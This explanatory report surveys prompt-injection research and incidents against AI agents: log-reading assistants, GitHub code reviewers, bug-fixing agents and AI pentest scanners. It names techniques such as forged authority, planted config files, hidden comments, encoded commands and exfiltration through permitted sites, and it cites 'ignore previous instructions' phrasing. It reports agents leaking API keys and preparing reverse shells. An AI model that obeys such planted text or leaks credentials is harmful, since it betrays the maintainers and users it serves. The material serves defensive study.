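Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials on three demonstration applications, with two agent designs, two models and three kinds of harmful repair. The agent proposed the attacker's repair in 90 per cent of trials. The rate was 96 per cent with GPT-4o and 84 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1. Among the applications, the rate was lowest, at 82 per cent, for a hotel booking application that logged only request URLs, because URL encoding garbled the attacker's text.

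The attack's success depended heavily on its wording. The researchers also tried ten standard injection phrases, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, and none worked. In about half of those runs, the agent recognised an attack and suggested countermeasures. The false diagnoses got past two commercial-grade injection detectors every time and a third detector 85 per cent of the time.

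Agents also made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details they had looked up, such as the exact version of the web server. An engineer reviewing the proposal would recognise those details and might trust the rest. The study didn't test this with real engineers, so the 90 per cent is how often agents proposed the harmful repair, and a careful reviewer could still stop some of those proposals.

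### Tests on security alerts

The AIOps agents were looking for technical faults. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested an assistant for a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's logs and alerts for attacks. For each combination of task, attack and defence, they gave GPT-4o mini 200 made-up log entries, 120 of which recorded an attack. In each of those 120, they had added the attacker's text to one field.

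Blunt orders to ignore previous instructions never got an attack labelled as harmless. Two techniques worked much better. One was a false claim of authority, such as a note that appeared to come from the centre's own administrator, and the other was text that imitated the end of the log entry, followed by a forged verdict. The table shows how often they succeeded with no defence and with the defence that did best on average. That defence labelled the fields as untrusted data and allowed the assistant only a few fixed outputs.

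| Task | False authority | Imitated end of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Label the entry | 68% → 33% | 17% → 16% |
| Summarise the incident | 49% → 24% | 96% → 38% |
| Recommend a response | 34% → 20% | 39% → 10% |

Pandey and Bhujang report that this defence cut the average success rate from 26.6 to 11.8 per cent. Those averages include two techniques that almost always failed, which an attacker would soon stop using. For the two techniques in the table, the average fell from about 51 to 24 per cent.

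The assistant was weakest at writing summaries. It usually left the attack out or described it mildly, and rarely called it harmless explicitly, so a monitoring rule that looks for the label "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

The study used one small, older model and artificial logs, so its exact rates probably don't hold for the best current models. But its main finding, which agrees with that of Pasquini and colleagues, is that crude commands fail while text that looks as if it belongs in the log often succeeds. A team that tests its log reader only with well-known injection phrases will therefore get a falsely reassuring result.

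### What cleaning the logs costs the analyst

Pasquini and colleagues propose removing the visitor's text before the agent sees it. Before deploying the agent, a team runs the attack program on its own application with a harmless marker as the text. If the marker appears in a telemetry entry, an outsider can put text there. A model then drafts a template for each of these entries that separates what the application wrote from what a visitor can control. During operation, ordinary software matches new entries against the templates and replaces each visitor-controlled value with a placeholder such as "User#12", always using the same placeholder for the same value.

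When the researchers repeated their attacks with this cleaning in place, every attack failed. The protection covers only the fields found during the preparation, so a new version of the application could open a gap by logging a new field. A team would have to repeat the preparation after each release and check the templates by hand.

The cleaning barely reduced the AIOps agent's success rate. On 12 fault-finding tasks with three attempts each, the agent succeeded 18 times without cleaning and 17 times with it. But these were faults such as a wrong port number, which have little to do with text written by visitors.

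Pasquini and colleagues argue, without having tested it, that their attack would also work on security operations centres. Their defence doesn't transfer as easily, because it replaces visitors' text with placeholders, and that text is often the main evidence in a security investigation. If a visitor puts part of a database command into the address of a product page, the assistant receives only a placeholder. It can still count how often the same value appeared and identify which machines sent it, but it can't distinguish an attempted SQL injection from a mistyped address.

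The original logs remain intact, so an analyst can always look up the real value, but doing so takes time that the assistant was meant to save. A team could recover some of that time by running conventional detection rules on the original text and giving the model only the result, such as "matches a known SQL injection pattern". The assistant would then miss attacks that no rule describes.

If the assistant needs the raw text, Pandey and Bhujang recommend that it cite the specific fields behind any "harmless" verdict, and that a person review the decision before anyone dismisses a serious alert. The analyst should check those fields in the original log, since the attacker's text may have influenced the assistant's summary.

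## What happens when an AI reviewer reads a stranger's pull request or bug report?

Anyone with an account on a public code-hosting site such as GitHub can propose a change to a project (a pull request) or report a problem (an issue). Many projects have an AI reviewer read these submissions before a person does. The reviewer often runs on a machine that holds some of the project's access keys, and it usually posts its findings where the submitter can read them.

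### How an AI reviewer runs

GitHub Actions is GitHub's automation service. A project describes each job in a workflow file, which also lists the events that start the job. Suppose an online shop keeps its code in a public project, and a stranger opens a pull request there.

1. The pull request starts the workflow on a runner, a temporary machine that GitHub provides.
2. The workflow copies the code onto the runner, often with the stranger's changes already merged in.
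3. A program on the runner assembles the model's input from the maintainers' instructions, the title and description of the pull request, and the changed code. The stranger wrote everything except the instructions.
4. The model examines the change. It may also use tools, for example to run shell commands on the runner.
5. The workflow posts the review as a comment on the pull request. In a public project, strangers can read both the comment and the log of the run.

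The runner usually holds two credentials. The API key gives access to the model at the project's expense and stays valid until someone revokes it. The GITHUB_TOKEN is a temporary key that GitHub creates for each job to let the workflow act on the project. Anyone who steals a token with write permission can change the project's code, but only until the job ends.

The reviewer therefore has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out, a combination Willison calls the lethal trifecta. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) counted the GitHub workflow files that referred to the main AI agents in September 2026, and found about 30,300 for Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 for Google's Gemini CLI Action. Some of these workflows may run only when a maintainer asks, so the number exposed to strangers is probably smaller.

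### Why the trigger matters

Strangers normally prepare a pull request in a fork, their own copy of the project. GitHub offers two triggers for such requests, and each runs a different version of the workflow file.

With `pull_request`, GitHub runs the version of the workflow file in the proposed change. The stranger could have edited that file to print every key on the runner, so GitHub withholds the project's secrets from forks and makes the token read-only.

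With `pull_request_target`, GitHub runs the project's own version of the workflow, which the stranger can't edit. GitHub therefore supplies the secrets and, depending on the settings, a token with write permission. This is reasonable for a fixed script that labels each pull request and never runs the stranger's code. But when the workflow calls an AI reviewer, the stranger's text can influence which commands run, even though the workflow file hasn't changed.

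Maintainers have a strong incentive to choose the riskier trigger because the AI reviewer can't work on pull requests from forks under `pull_request`, where GitHub withholds secrets, including the model's API key. Isbarov and colleagues had to switch to the riskier trigger to test Google's standard workflow on such requests. Issues don't come from forks, so a workflow triggered by a new issue or issue comment can use the project's secrets by default.

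A maintainer can also insist on approving each run. This stops an attack only if the maintainer refuses the run, because an approved run is as exposed as an automatic one.

### Comment and Control

On April 15, 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan disclosed attacks on three widely used agents, two of which Guan had tested with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) names the technique after "command and control", the channel through which attackers direct hacked machines. The attacker sends the instructions and collects the stolen keys through GitHub, without needing a server.

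| Agent | Entry point | Exit path | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a pull request | Comment on the pull request; log of the run | Anthropic API key, GITHUB_TOKEN |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Title of an issue and comments on it | Public comment on the issue | Gemini API key |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden text in an issue | File in a pull request that Copilot opens | GITHUB_TOKEN, Copilot API token, personal access token, one-time job code |

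Anthropic's reviewer pasted the pull request's title into the model's input. The reviewer placed no limits on the model's tools, and the model's process inherited every key on the runner. Guan wrote a title that appeared to end the quoted material and then told the model to list the running processes with their settings, which included the keys. The model put the result in its report as a "security finding", and the workflow published it. The keys also appeared in the log, where maintainers rarely look.

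Techzine reports that the researchers attacked Gemini by opening an issue with a prompt injection in its title and adding comments with increasingly forceful instructions, including a fake instruction section. Gemini then posted its own API key as a comment.

Copilot's agent works only on issues that someone has assigned to it. Guan put the instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display but the agent still receives. A maintainer would see a harmless request for debugging and might well assign it to the agent.

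GitHub had added three protections around Copilot's model, and the attack got past all of them:

- GitHub removed sensitive keys from the shell in which the agent ran commands. Other processes on the same machine still had them, and the shell could read those processes' settings.
- A scanner searched each change for strings that look like keys. The planted instructions had the agent encode the data first, so the scanner found no match.
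- A firewall allowed connections only to approved addresses. The agent has to send its work to github.com, so the stolen keys left by that route.

These attacks were demonstrations by researchers, and not every project that uses the agents was exposed. Guan acknowledges that GitHub withholds secrets from forks by default, so a stranger could use the Claude attack only against projects that had chosen to share secrets with forks. The attacks on Gemini and Copilot started from issues, where this protection doesn't apply.

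### How the vendors responded

Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid a $100 bounty. It blocked the command Guan used to list processes and added security advice to the documentation, including a warning that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan objects that the model can get the same information in other ways, and recommends allowing only the few tools that a review needs.

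Google paid $1,337. In SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan said that Google added protective instructions to the system prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged. This fix looks weak, because such instructions gave inconsistent protection to the custom GPTs that Shen and colleagues tested. The strength of Anthropic's fix is less certain, because Guan hadn't fully tried to bypass it.

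GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then used Copilot's code to show that GitHub had intended the filter to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report, paid $500 and called the exposure a known architectural limitation that it was working to reduce.

*Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reported that none of the three companies had published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier when the attacks became public. Security tools use these public reference numbers for flaws to warn people who have a vulnerable version installed. Guan told Lyons that some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version. Those users would not have received the improvements automatically and had no official notice that they needed them.

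### Instructions in the project's own files

Coding agents also read configuration files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in which a project's maintainers explain how the agent should work. Isbarov and colleagues found that a stranger can add or change these files in a pull request. If the workflow copies the proposed version onto the runner, the agent loads the stranger's file as guidance from the maintainers before it starts reviewing. The best models increasingly resist instructions in a pull request's description, but here the software presents the attacker's text as trustworthy.

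The researchers ran real workflows in temporary GitHub projects. They tried eleven kinds of attack on five workflows that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and ran each attack five times. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one high-severity attack in the configurations they tested. Some attacks stole a credential, and others made the reviewer overlook a malicious change.

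One attack worked because GitHub's standard component for copying code onto the runner also saved the GITHUB_TOKEN in a settings file inside the project folder, where the agent could read it. Isbarov and colleagues found this only after the sandbox or network rules had blocked three simpler attempts. They also checked whether existing simulators would have predicted the real results. Of 69 possible attack routes, 14 worked on GitHub. The best simulator, AgentDojo, missed ten of the 14, and two others missed all of them. Their designers never meant them to imitate GitHub's runners, but a team that relied on one could easily conclude that its reviewer was safe.

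Google fixed a related flaw in April 2026. When Gemini CLI ran without a user present, it automatically trusted its working folder and loaded settings from it, according to the advisory text in Corgea's *Gemini CLI*. An attacker who could get a malicious settings file into that folder could run commands on the host machine before the sandbox started, as MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* explains. Better training against prompt injection would not have helped, because the attack didn't depend on the model following injected instructions.

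OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) dates Google's advisory to April 24 and gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. The CVE identifier became public on June 24, according to Lutra Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026). Google fixed the flaw in version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI and version 0.1.22 of the GitHub action. The action normally fetches the latest Gemini CLI, but projects that had specified an older version had to upgrade it themselves, according to the advisory text in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208* (2026).

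Ordinary source code can carry instructions too. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on Claude Code and Codex that occurs when a user asks them to assess the security of someone else's library. The attacker spreads the planted text through the library's code and needs no configuration file or plugin. The attack relies on modes, included in the standard products, in which the agents approve many of their own actions. Asking an agent to check whether a library is safe may therefore put the machine at risk.

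### A permitted website as an exit

GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes how Claude Code could fetch pages from some websites without asking the user, including every page on huggingface.co, where anyone can publish AI models. A planted instruction could make Claude Code request files from the attacker's pages there. Hugging Face counts each request as a download, so the attacker could encode stolen data in the requests and recover it from the download counts.

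Anthropic disclosed the flaw in June 2026 and fixed it in version 2.1.163. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) rates its severity as medium (6.0). According to the advisory text in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50594* (2026), an attacker had to get text into Claude Code's input to exploit the flaw, and users with automatic updates enabled received the fix automatically.

The weakness resembles the one in Copilot's firewall. Both products allowed access to a well-known website where the attacker could also publish or read material. A list of approved sites gives little protection if it includes sites open to everyone.

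Researchers at Novee Security helped find both the Claude Code and Gemini flaws. Anthropic and Google issued advisories and CVE identifiers for them, but had not done so for Guan's findings by April 15.

### Bug reports that ask for a harmful repair

A repair agent reads a bug report, changes the code and proposes the change as a patch. A bug report is already a request to change something, so an attacker doesn't need to hide an instruction in it.

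*Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (Przymus, Happe and Cito, 2026; first released in September 2025) tested how an AI repair agent handles harmful bug reports, using 51 reports about five well-known Python projects, including the web frameworks Django and Flask. A small open model wrote the reports in the style of a hurried, annoyed developer. One report complained that a recent security fix in Django rejected legitimate web pages, and it asked for the new check to be removed. The repair agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, removed the check, which brought back the old flaw.

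SWE-agent produced a patch for every report, and 46 of the 51 patches (90 per cent) did what the attacker wanted. The table also shows how many reports the best filter flagged before the repair and how many patches GitHub Copilot made a security comment on afterwards.

| Purpose of the report | Reports | Patch served the attacker | Best filter flagged the report | Copilot raised a concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
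| Undo an earlier security fix | 14 | 13 | 6 | 8 |
| Add insecure code | 14 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Leak secrets or run commands during testing | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Waste computing and reviewers' time | 13 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 51 | 46 | 24 | 30 |

The 90 per cent success rate includes 13 reports meant only to waste effort. Without them, the rate is still 33 out of 38, or 87 per cent. Success means that the patch served the attacker's purpose, but a maintainer would still have had to accept it.

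The best filter, OpenAI's o4-mini with a short instruction to look for anything suspicious, caught 47 per cent of the harmful reports. Filters made specifically to detect attacks did much worse. Meta's two PromptGuard models together caught three reports, IBM's Granite Guardian caught five and Meta's LlamaGuard caught none. This is understandable, since many of the reports contained nothing that looks like a jailbreak or prompt injection, and a request to remove a troublesome check is suspicious only to someone who knows why the check exists.

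The o4-mini filter also flagged three of 100 real reports from one of the projects. Most projects receive far more honest reports than malicious ones, so even a 3% rate can produce many more false alarms than detections. If one report in a thousand were malicious, the filter would raise about 30 false alarms per thousand reports and miss the real attack about half the time.

Checks on the finished patches also had gaps. CodeQL, a conventional code scanner, flagged none of the 51, and 35 caused no additional test failures. Copilot raised a relevant concern about 30, but only one of these was in its high-confidence comments. For 17 patches, it put a concern in its low-confidence comments, which stay hidden until someone opens them. Even if a person had read and acted on every comment, 16 of the 51 attacks would have got past both the best filter and Copilot's review.

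Writing a harmful bug report cost about $0.0003, checking one with o4-mini cost about $0.003, and attempting a repair cost about $0.87. An attacker can therefore send thousands of reports for a few dollars, while a project that automatically tries to repair every reported bug could spend thousands of dollars on them.

The study used one repair agent with a model from 2025, so current models may refuse more of these requests. Przymus and colleagues also thought people who read the reports carefully would recognise most of them as harmful. Requests to undo a security fix were harder to spot, because such fixes can break things and developers sometimes reverse them.

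### Wrong verdicts from a reviewer that follows its instructions

An attacker may only want the reviewer to approve a bad change. Some try to dictate the verdict directly. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) classed 43 pieces of hidden text on GitHub as attacks, and 19 per cent of these were attempts to forge the agent's verdict, in one case with a fake note from an automatic classifier. An attacker can also influence the verdict through the code alone, in which case the reviewer does what the maintainers asked but reaches the wrong conclusion.

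Li, Li and colleagues (2025) describe their version of this attack, Flashboom, in *Make a Feint to the East While Attacking in the West*. It adds a distracting function to code that contains a real flaw. In one example, the vulnerable code was a blockchain game that held players' money. The researchers added a withdrawal function with a well-known type of flaw and a guard that made the function safe. A reviewer can focus on the withdrawal function, see that the guard works and report no problems, missing the flaw in the game.

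To find good distractions, the researchers' software measured which functions in a large collection of code received the most attention from a model. It then inserted the most distracting functions into 128 blockchain programs with known flaws. The blinding rate was the share of programs in which a model reported a flaw before the insertion but none afterwards. It ranged from 17 per cent for Phi-3 to 96 per cent for CodeLlama.

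The CodeLlama figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model had initially reported flaws in only 27 of the programs, and harmless names alone made it miss them 70 per cent of the time. Mistral is a better example because the distraction made it miss flaws in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for a randomly chosen function and none for harmless names.

Li and colleagues attribute the effect to attention, because the vulnerable function received less of it after the code was inserted. The explanation is plausible, but they measured attention only in successful attacks, and almost any added code draws some attention away from the rest. A comparison with failed attacks would have tested the explanation better.

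Attackers often don't know which model a project uses. One distraction designed on an open model also caused GPT-4o to miss flaws in 55 per cent of cases, but most of the others worked less than 5 per cent of the time. In a separate test, GitHub Copilot found seven problems in a blockchain program, including the serious one. After the researchers added a distraction, it listed ten other problems but missed the serious one. A long list of minor findings could easily convince a maintainer that the review had been thorough.

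People did no better. Of 36 developers who examined altered code with Copilot's help, none noticed the distraction, but 28 recognised simpler tricks, such as a comment falsely calling the code secure.

A different attack exploits a model's familiarity with common code. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (2025) describes code that looks like a well-known routine but contains a small, important bug. Models tend to treat the code as the usual routine, and they missed such bugs even when explicitly warned. The attack also transferred across models and programming languages.

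### Malicious code that looks like a mistake

An attacker can also let the reviewer find the dangerous code but misjudge its purpose. *PhantomSkill* (Lin and Yu, 2026) introduces a technique called VulMask, which rewrites an openly malicious script to look like it contains an ordinary programming mistake. A script that steals passwords might become one that handles its input carelessly, and the attacker can later supply input that triggers the theft. Even a person who finds the mistake can't easily prove that it was deliberate.

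Lin and Yu hid these scripts in skills for coding agents. They tested whether agents warned the user, refused or asked for confirmation, and whether security scanners flagged the scripts as malicious.

| Reviewer | Open malice flagged | Disguised malice flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in the coding tool Cursor | 25.4% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Cursor | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| Cisco's scanner with fixed rules | 24.0% | 17.1% |
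| Cisco's scanner with GPT-4o | 100% | 76.3% |
| Snyk's agent scanner | 100% | 98.9% |

The choice of model affected the attacks' success far more than the disguise did. With GPT-5.5, the disguised attack succeeded 58.8 per cent of the time, compared with 46.3 per cent for the openly malicious script. With Opus 4.7, each succeeded 3.3 per cent of the time. Part of the disguised version's advantage with GPT-5.5 may have come from better engineering, because it kept the skill's normal functions working in 96.6 per cent of trials, compared with 73.3 per cent for the open version.

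The same experiments suggest that distraction may be losing its effect. Lin and Yu also tested Li and colleagues' distraction method on GPT-5.5, and the agent raised a warning in 27.2 per cent of trials, slightly more often than for malicious code with no distraction. This is only indirect evidence about code review, because the agent was deciding whether to run a script rather than searching for flaws.

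The fixed-rule version of the Cisco scanner reported a vulnerability in every disguised script, and the GPT-4o version did so in 98.9 per cent. But a team might block malware immediately and put an ordinary vulnerability on a list to fix later. Lin and Yu recommend against giving exploitable flaws in skills a low priority, and the same policy makes sense for a stranger's pull request. Maintainers who refuse to merge any exploitable flaw don't need to work out whether the contributor put it there deliberately.

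## How can a web application hijack the AI scanner that is testing it?

A scanner tests a running application by sending requests and examining the responses. Anyone who can add text to the application's pages can therefore add text to what the scanner reads. In an online shop, that includes every customer who can write a review.

### How an AI scanner decides what to do

A conventional scanner crawls an application by following its links, sends crafted inputs to each form it finds, and checks the responses for known signs of a flaw. If a shop displays each order at an address that ends in the order number, the scanner might add a quotation mark to the number and look for a database error in the response, which would suggest SQL injection. It cannot determine that the page shows an order, or that only one customer should be able to see it.

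An AI scanner can work this out from the page. It might log in as one customer, request an order using another customer's order number and check whether the shop reveals that customer's address. PortSwigger says conventional scanners may overlook problems such as flaws in business logic. AI scanners are also better at processes with several steps, such as placing an order, where conventional scanners often get stuck.

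Zeng, Luo and Li (2026), in *WebMaze*, examined six AI scanners and penetration testers and found the same loop in all of them:

1. **Perception.** The software collects a page, a server response or the output of a security tool.
2. **Decision.** The model combines this with a record of what it has already tried and chooses the next action, such as opening a page, submitting a form or sending a test input.
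3. **Feedback.** The software adds the result to the record, and the loop starts again.

Because of this record, a planted sentence can influence decisions that the scanner makes much later, on other pages.

Some scanners give the model a much smaller role. *SpiderSapien* (2026) describes one that uses a model only to fill in forms. In tests on nine open-source applications, it reached on average at least 46 per cent more of the code than any of six other scanners, so a scanner can explore well without a model planning every step. A hostile review might affect what this scanner types into a form, but could not easily send it to a particular page. However, SpiderSapien tests only for XSS, so it would miss a flaw that lets one customer read another's order.

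Zeng and colleagues also measured how strongly an application can steer a scanner that does plan from what it reads. Their defence against hostile scanners inserts links that people are unlikely to click, such as a link one pixel wide, into the site's real pages. These links lead to a generated copy of the site with connected pages and working forms. Across twelve applications and three scanners, fake pages made up an average of 93.0 per cent of the distinct pages that the scanners requested. Warning the scanners about the decoys barely helped, as the average share still ranged from 85.6 to 94.8 per cent. A scanner that ignored every hidden link and form would miss genuine parts of the site, because real applications use them too.

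These percentages show that a long list of visited pages is poor evidence of a thorough scan. They don't measure how much of the real application the scanners missed, since the fake part can contain far more pages than the real one. An owner who forgot to switch off such a defence before an authorised test could get a detailed report about pages that don't matter.

### From a product review to an action

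Suppose an AI scanner tests the shop every week, logged in as a staff member, and the attacker has an ordinary customer account. The attack PortSwigger describes would go as follows.

1. The attacker posts a review of a kettle. After a remark about the kettle, the review reports a supposed security problem and explains how to confirm it. The shop stores the review like any other.
2. The scanner reaches the kettle's page during its crawl, and the software passes the text of the page to the model.
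3. The model treats the report as something to act on. Its next tool call contains the action that the attacker described.
4. The scanner sends the request with its staff login. The shop receives a valid request from an authorised account and carries it out.

The review can sit on the page for weeks before a scan. The attack doesn't require a conventional flaw in the shop, because escaping the HTML characters in a review doesn't change its wording.

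A scanner can avoid some traps by removing text that visitors can't see. Zeng and colleagues mention an earlier defence, CHeaT, that hides false vulnerability reports in HTML comments, and a scanner can delete all comments before the model reads the page. But if the trap is in a product review, which visitors can see, deleting the review would prevent the scanner from testing the review feature properly.

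The wording of the planted text strongly affects whether the attack works. According to PortSwigger, a bare order to delete a user is less likely to work than text that seems to come from an administrator or a security researcher. Presenting the action as a way to verify a finding, or warning that data will be lost if nobody acts, also helps. In Pandey and Bhujang's log experiments, false claims of authority likewise succeeded where blunt orders failed.

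PortSwigger warns people who test scanners that several planted instructions on one page can confuse the model, and suggests spreading them over different places. A real attacker can spread them too, so deleting one suspicious review doesn't make the site safe to scan. PortSwigger explains how the attack works but gives no success rates, and it warns that the live model behind its practice labs can be unpredictable.

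### What a hijacked scanner can do

The most direct harm is a change made with the scanner's account, such as PortSwigger's examples of deleting users and modifying account settings. An administrator's login increases the possible damage, but an ordinary user's login can be enough. In PortSwigger's lab on destructive actions, the scanner has one user's login, and the task is to get that user's account deleted. A team can't solve the problem by forbidding the scanner to submit forms, because many flaws appear only after a form is submitted. The application's log will also record the change under the scanner's account, so investigators may mistake the attack for a malfunction.

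A hijacked scanner can also publish private data. During its normal work, it may open a configuration page that only administrators can see, or call an internal service that returns access keys. The attacker uses the planted review to instruct the model to post what it has found in a public comment or feedback field, where the attacker can read it. In PortSwigger's *Lab* on stealing data, the planted comment is disguised as a report that the site fails to hide keys in comments. The obvious way to check such a report is to post a key, which the attacker can then read.

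A firewall that lets the scanner contact only the shop it is testing would not stop this leak, because the scanner posts the data to the shop and the attacker collects it there. GitHub's firewall had the same weakness when Copilot's agent leaked keys through github.com.

The third harm is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a server to send a request that the attacker couldn't send directly. SSRF normally depends on a flaw, such as a feature that fetches any address a user enters, but an AI scanner can send almost any request by design. It also often runs inside the company's network.

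PortSwigger's main example uses the Host header, the part of a web request that names the intended site. Many organisations have a front-end server that uses this header to route each request to an internal machine.

1. The planted text tells the scanner to request an admin page, with the address of an internal machine in the Host header.
2. The scanner sends the request to the shop's front-end server, as it would in any test.
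3. The front-end server follows the header and forwards the request to the internal machine, which returns its admin page.
4. The scanner gives the page to the model, which follows the rest of the planted text and posts the contents as a comment.

A rule that checks only which machine the scanner connects to would allow all of this, because every connection goes to the shop. The altered header wouldn't stand out in the scanner's records either, since testers routinely change it to look for this flaw. PortSwigger lists two other ways to misdirect a request: pages that forward visitors to any address, and differences in how two programs interpret the same URL.

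An attacker gains little from hijacking the scanner if the front-end server accepts such requests from the public internet, because the attacker can then send them directly. Hijacking it becomes useful when only machines inside the network can reach the flawed server. PortSwigger recommends separate test accounts and checks enforced by the server. These would limit the first two harms more than this one, because an internal service may not require a login.

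### Stealing the scanner's own login

An attacker may try to steal the password the scanner uses to log in. Many applications use single sign-on, in which a separate service, the identity provider, checks the user's password and then sends the user back to the application. In *Pwning AI Pentesters*, a talk at the TROOPERS security conference, Vervier (2026) described planting references to a fake identity provider in support tickets, forum posts and user profiles. One might look like a helpdesk notice about a move to a new login service. The agent finds the fake provider's address while exploring the application and tries to log in there, which sends its password to the attacker.

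The fake provider can then return plausible errors, such as an expired password or a request for a second code, which encourage the agent to try its other credentials, according to TROOPERS's summary of the talk *Counteroffensive AI*. The attacker can plant such references on thousands of sites and wait for somebody to test them with an AI agent. A tracking code in each address shows which site a stolen password belongs to.

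Vervier doesn't consider this prompt injection, because the planted text contains no command to the model. The text works more like the false write-ups that Park and colleagues planted, which misled an agent about the facts so that it reached the harmful conclusion itself.

Vervier argues that a list of approved providers can't solve the problem, because agents have to follow redirects to outside domains and many companies run their own providers. This seems too pessimistic when a company tests its own application, since it should know which providers the application uses and can configure the scanner to send the password only to them. The argument is stronger for outside testers working with an undocumented system. Vervier reports no success rates, so it is unclear how often the trick works on current agents.

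### Four stages of an attack on CAI

In August 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning measured the success rates of hijacking attacks on Cybersecurity AI (CAI), an open-source framework for AI penetration testing from Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath describe CAI as a group of specialised agents that can run on many different models. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning set up a hostile web server and asked CAI to assess it. Their main attack had four stages.

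1. **First contact.** The agent requests the server's headers. They show an ordinary Python web server, and the agent decides to look further.
2. **Retrieval.** The agent downloads the page. It contains a note, styled as a message to the system, that announces a vulnerability. If the user has asked for exploitation, the note continues, the agent should run a certain encoded command.
3. **Decoding.** The agent reports that it has found a vulnerability and decodes the command to see what it does.
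4. **Attempted takeover.** The command would open a reverse shell, a connection from the tester's machine to the attacker's through which the attacker can type commands. The agent prepares to run it, and the researchers intercept it.

The note suits the agent's task unusually well. CAI's instructions were to exploit flaws automatically where possible, and the note supplies both a flaw and an exploit. The note's command applies only if the user has asked for exploitation, which is true in practically every penetration test. The encoding hides the command from simple keyword filters and makes it look like a discovery, because testers find encoded secrets on real sites. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning add that models have been trained on thousands of security texts in which someone finds a flaw and then exploits it. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it.

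Decoding the string was sensible, and a human tester would probably have done the same. The agent's mistake was to run the command after seeing the decoded text. A command that exploits the server should give the tester some access to the server, but this one did the reverse.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think that the labels CAI put around the server's response, to mark it as data, made the agent more vulnerable because the model took them as a sign that the content was trustworthy. They may be right, but they didn't run the same attack without the labels, so the experiment shows only that the labels failed to protect the agent. Ye and colleagues found that writing style can outweigh a role label, which would explain the failure even if the labels didn't make the model trust the content more.

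Other variants worked without a ready-made command for a remote shell. In one, the page got the agent to submit a form containing its machine's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys. The researchers' server received them, along with an access key for CAI. In another, the agent wrote its own program, with error handling, to open a reverse shell. A filter that looks for malicious code in web pages would miss that variant because the code doesn't exist until the agent writes it.

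### How often the attacks worked

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tried 14 variants of the attack ten times each. The attacks succeeded against the agent in 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4 per cent) and took about 20 seconds on average.

| Category | Variants | Successful attempts | Time to compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct commands | 2 | 20 of 20 (100%) | under 10 s |
| Encoded commands | 4 | 39 of 40 (97.5%) | under 20 s |
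| Commands assembled from shell variables | 2 | 19 of 20 (95%) | under 18 s |
| Scripts written first and run later | 2 | 18 of 20 (90%) | under 30 s |
| Lookalike Unicode characters | 2 | 17 of 20 (85%) | under 25 s |
| Commands started from Python | 1 | 8 of 10 (80%) | under 22 s |
| Instructions hidden in comments | 1 | 7 of 10 (70%) | under 15 s |
| Total | 14 | 128 of 140 (91.4%) | about 20 s on average |

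The paper also reports a success rate of 100 per cent, because all 14 variants worked at least once. The 91.4 per cent figure is the better guide to how likely a single attempt is to succeed.

The ranking of the categories is less reliable than the total because, with only ten attempts, the true rate for hidden comments could easily be 50 or 90 per cent.

The paper is also unclear about how well protected the agent was. It describes the systems as unprotected in its results, but says elsewhere that the variants worked despite already active guardrails. It draws conclusions about AI security agents in general, but all 140 attempts were against CAI, and the results aren't broken down by model. Newer models are probably harder to fool with a note like this one. Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) consider explicit planted instructions mostly ineffective against modern models and defences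 in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*.

### Four layers of defence

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning then built a defence with four layers:

- **Isolation.** CAI can run its commands in a disposable container, so that a successful attack doesn't immediately reach the tester's own machine. The researchers warn that a flaw in the container software could still let an attacker out.
- **Checks on downloaded pages.** When the agent fetches a page with one of two common command-line tools, software searches the response for known attack patterns and returns an error if it finds one. It wraps all outside content in a label that marks it as data only.
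- **Checks on new files.** The software refuses to save scripts that decode a hidden command and run it.
- **Checks on inputs and commands.** Pattern matching and a model examine incoming text for subtler attacks. Other rules block outgoing web requests that would insert the result of a shell command, as in the theft of the environment variables.

With these guardrails on, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. The checks added an average of 12.3 milliseconds and raised processor use from 23.4 to 25.1 per cent, an overhead too small to justify leaving them off.

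The zero result is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the same researchers wrote both the attacks and the defence they tested against them. One rule for downloaded pages looks for a particular phrase followed by the characters that begin a shell substitution, and that phrase appears word for word in two of the attacks printed in the paper. An attacker can get past that rule by rewording the phrase, and can read the rules beforehand because CAI is open source.

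Repeating each attack ten times doesn't help much either. A fixed pattern blocks the same text every time, so the 140 attempts are closer to 14 independent tests. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate $p$ that is still consistent with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

This gives 2.1 per cent for $n = 140$ and 19 per cent for $n = 14$. Both figures assume that future attacks resemble the ones in the test, but a competent attacker would deliberately use different ones.

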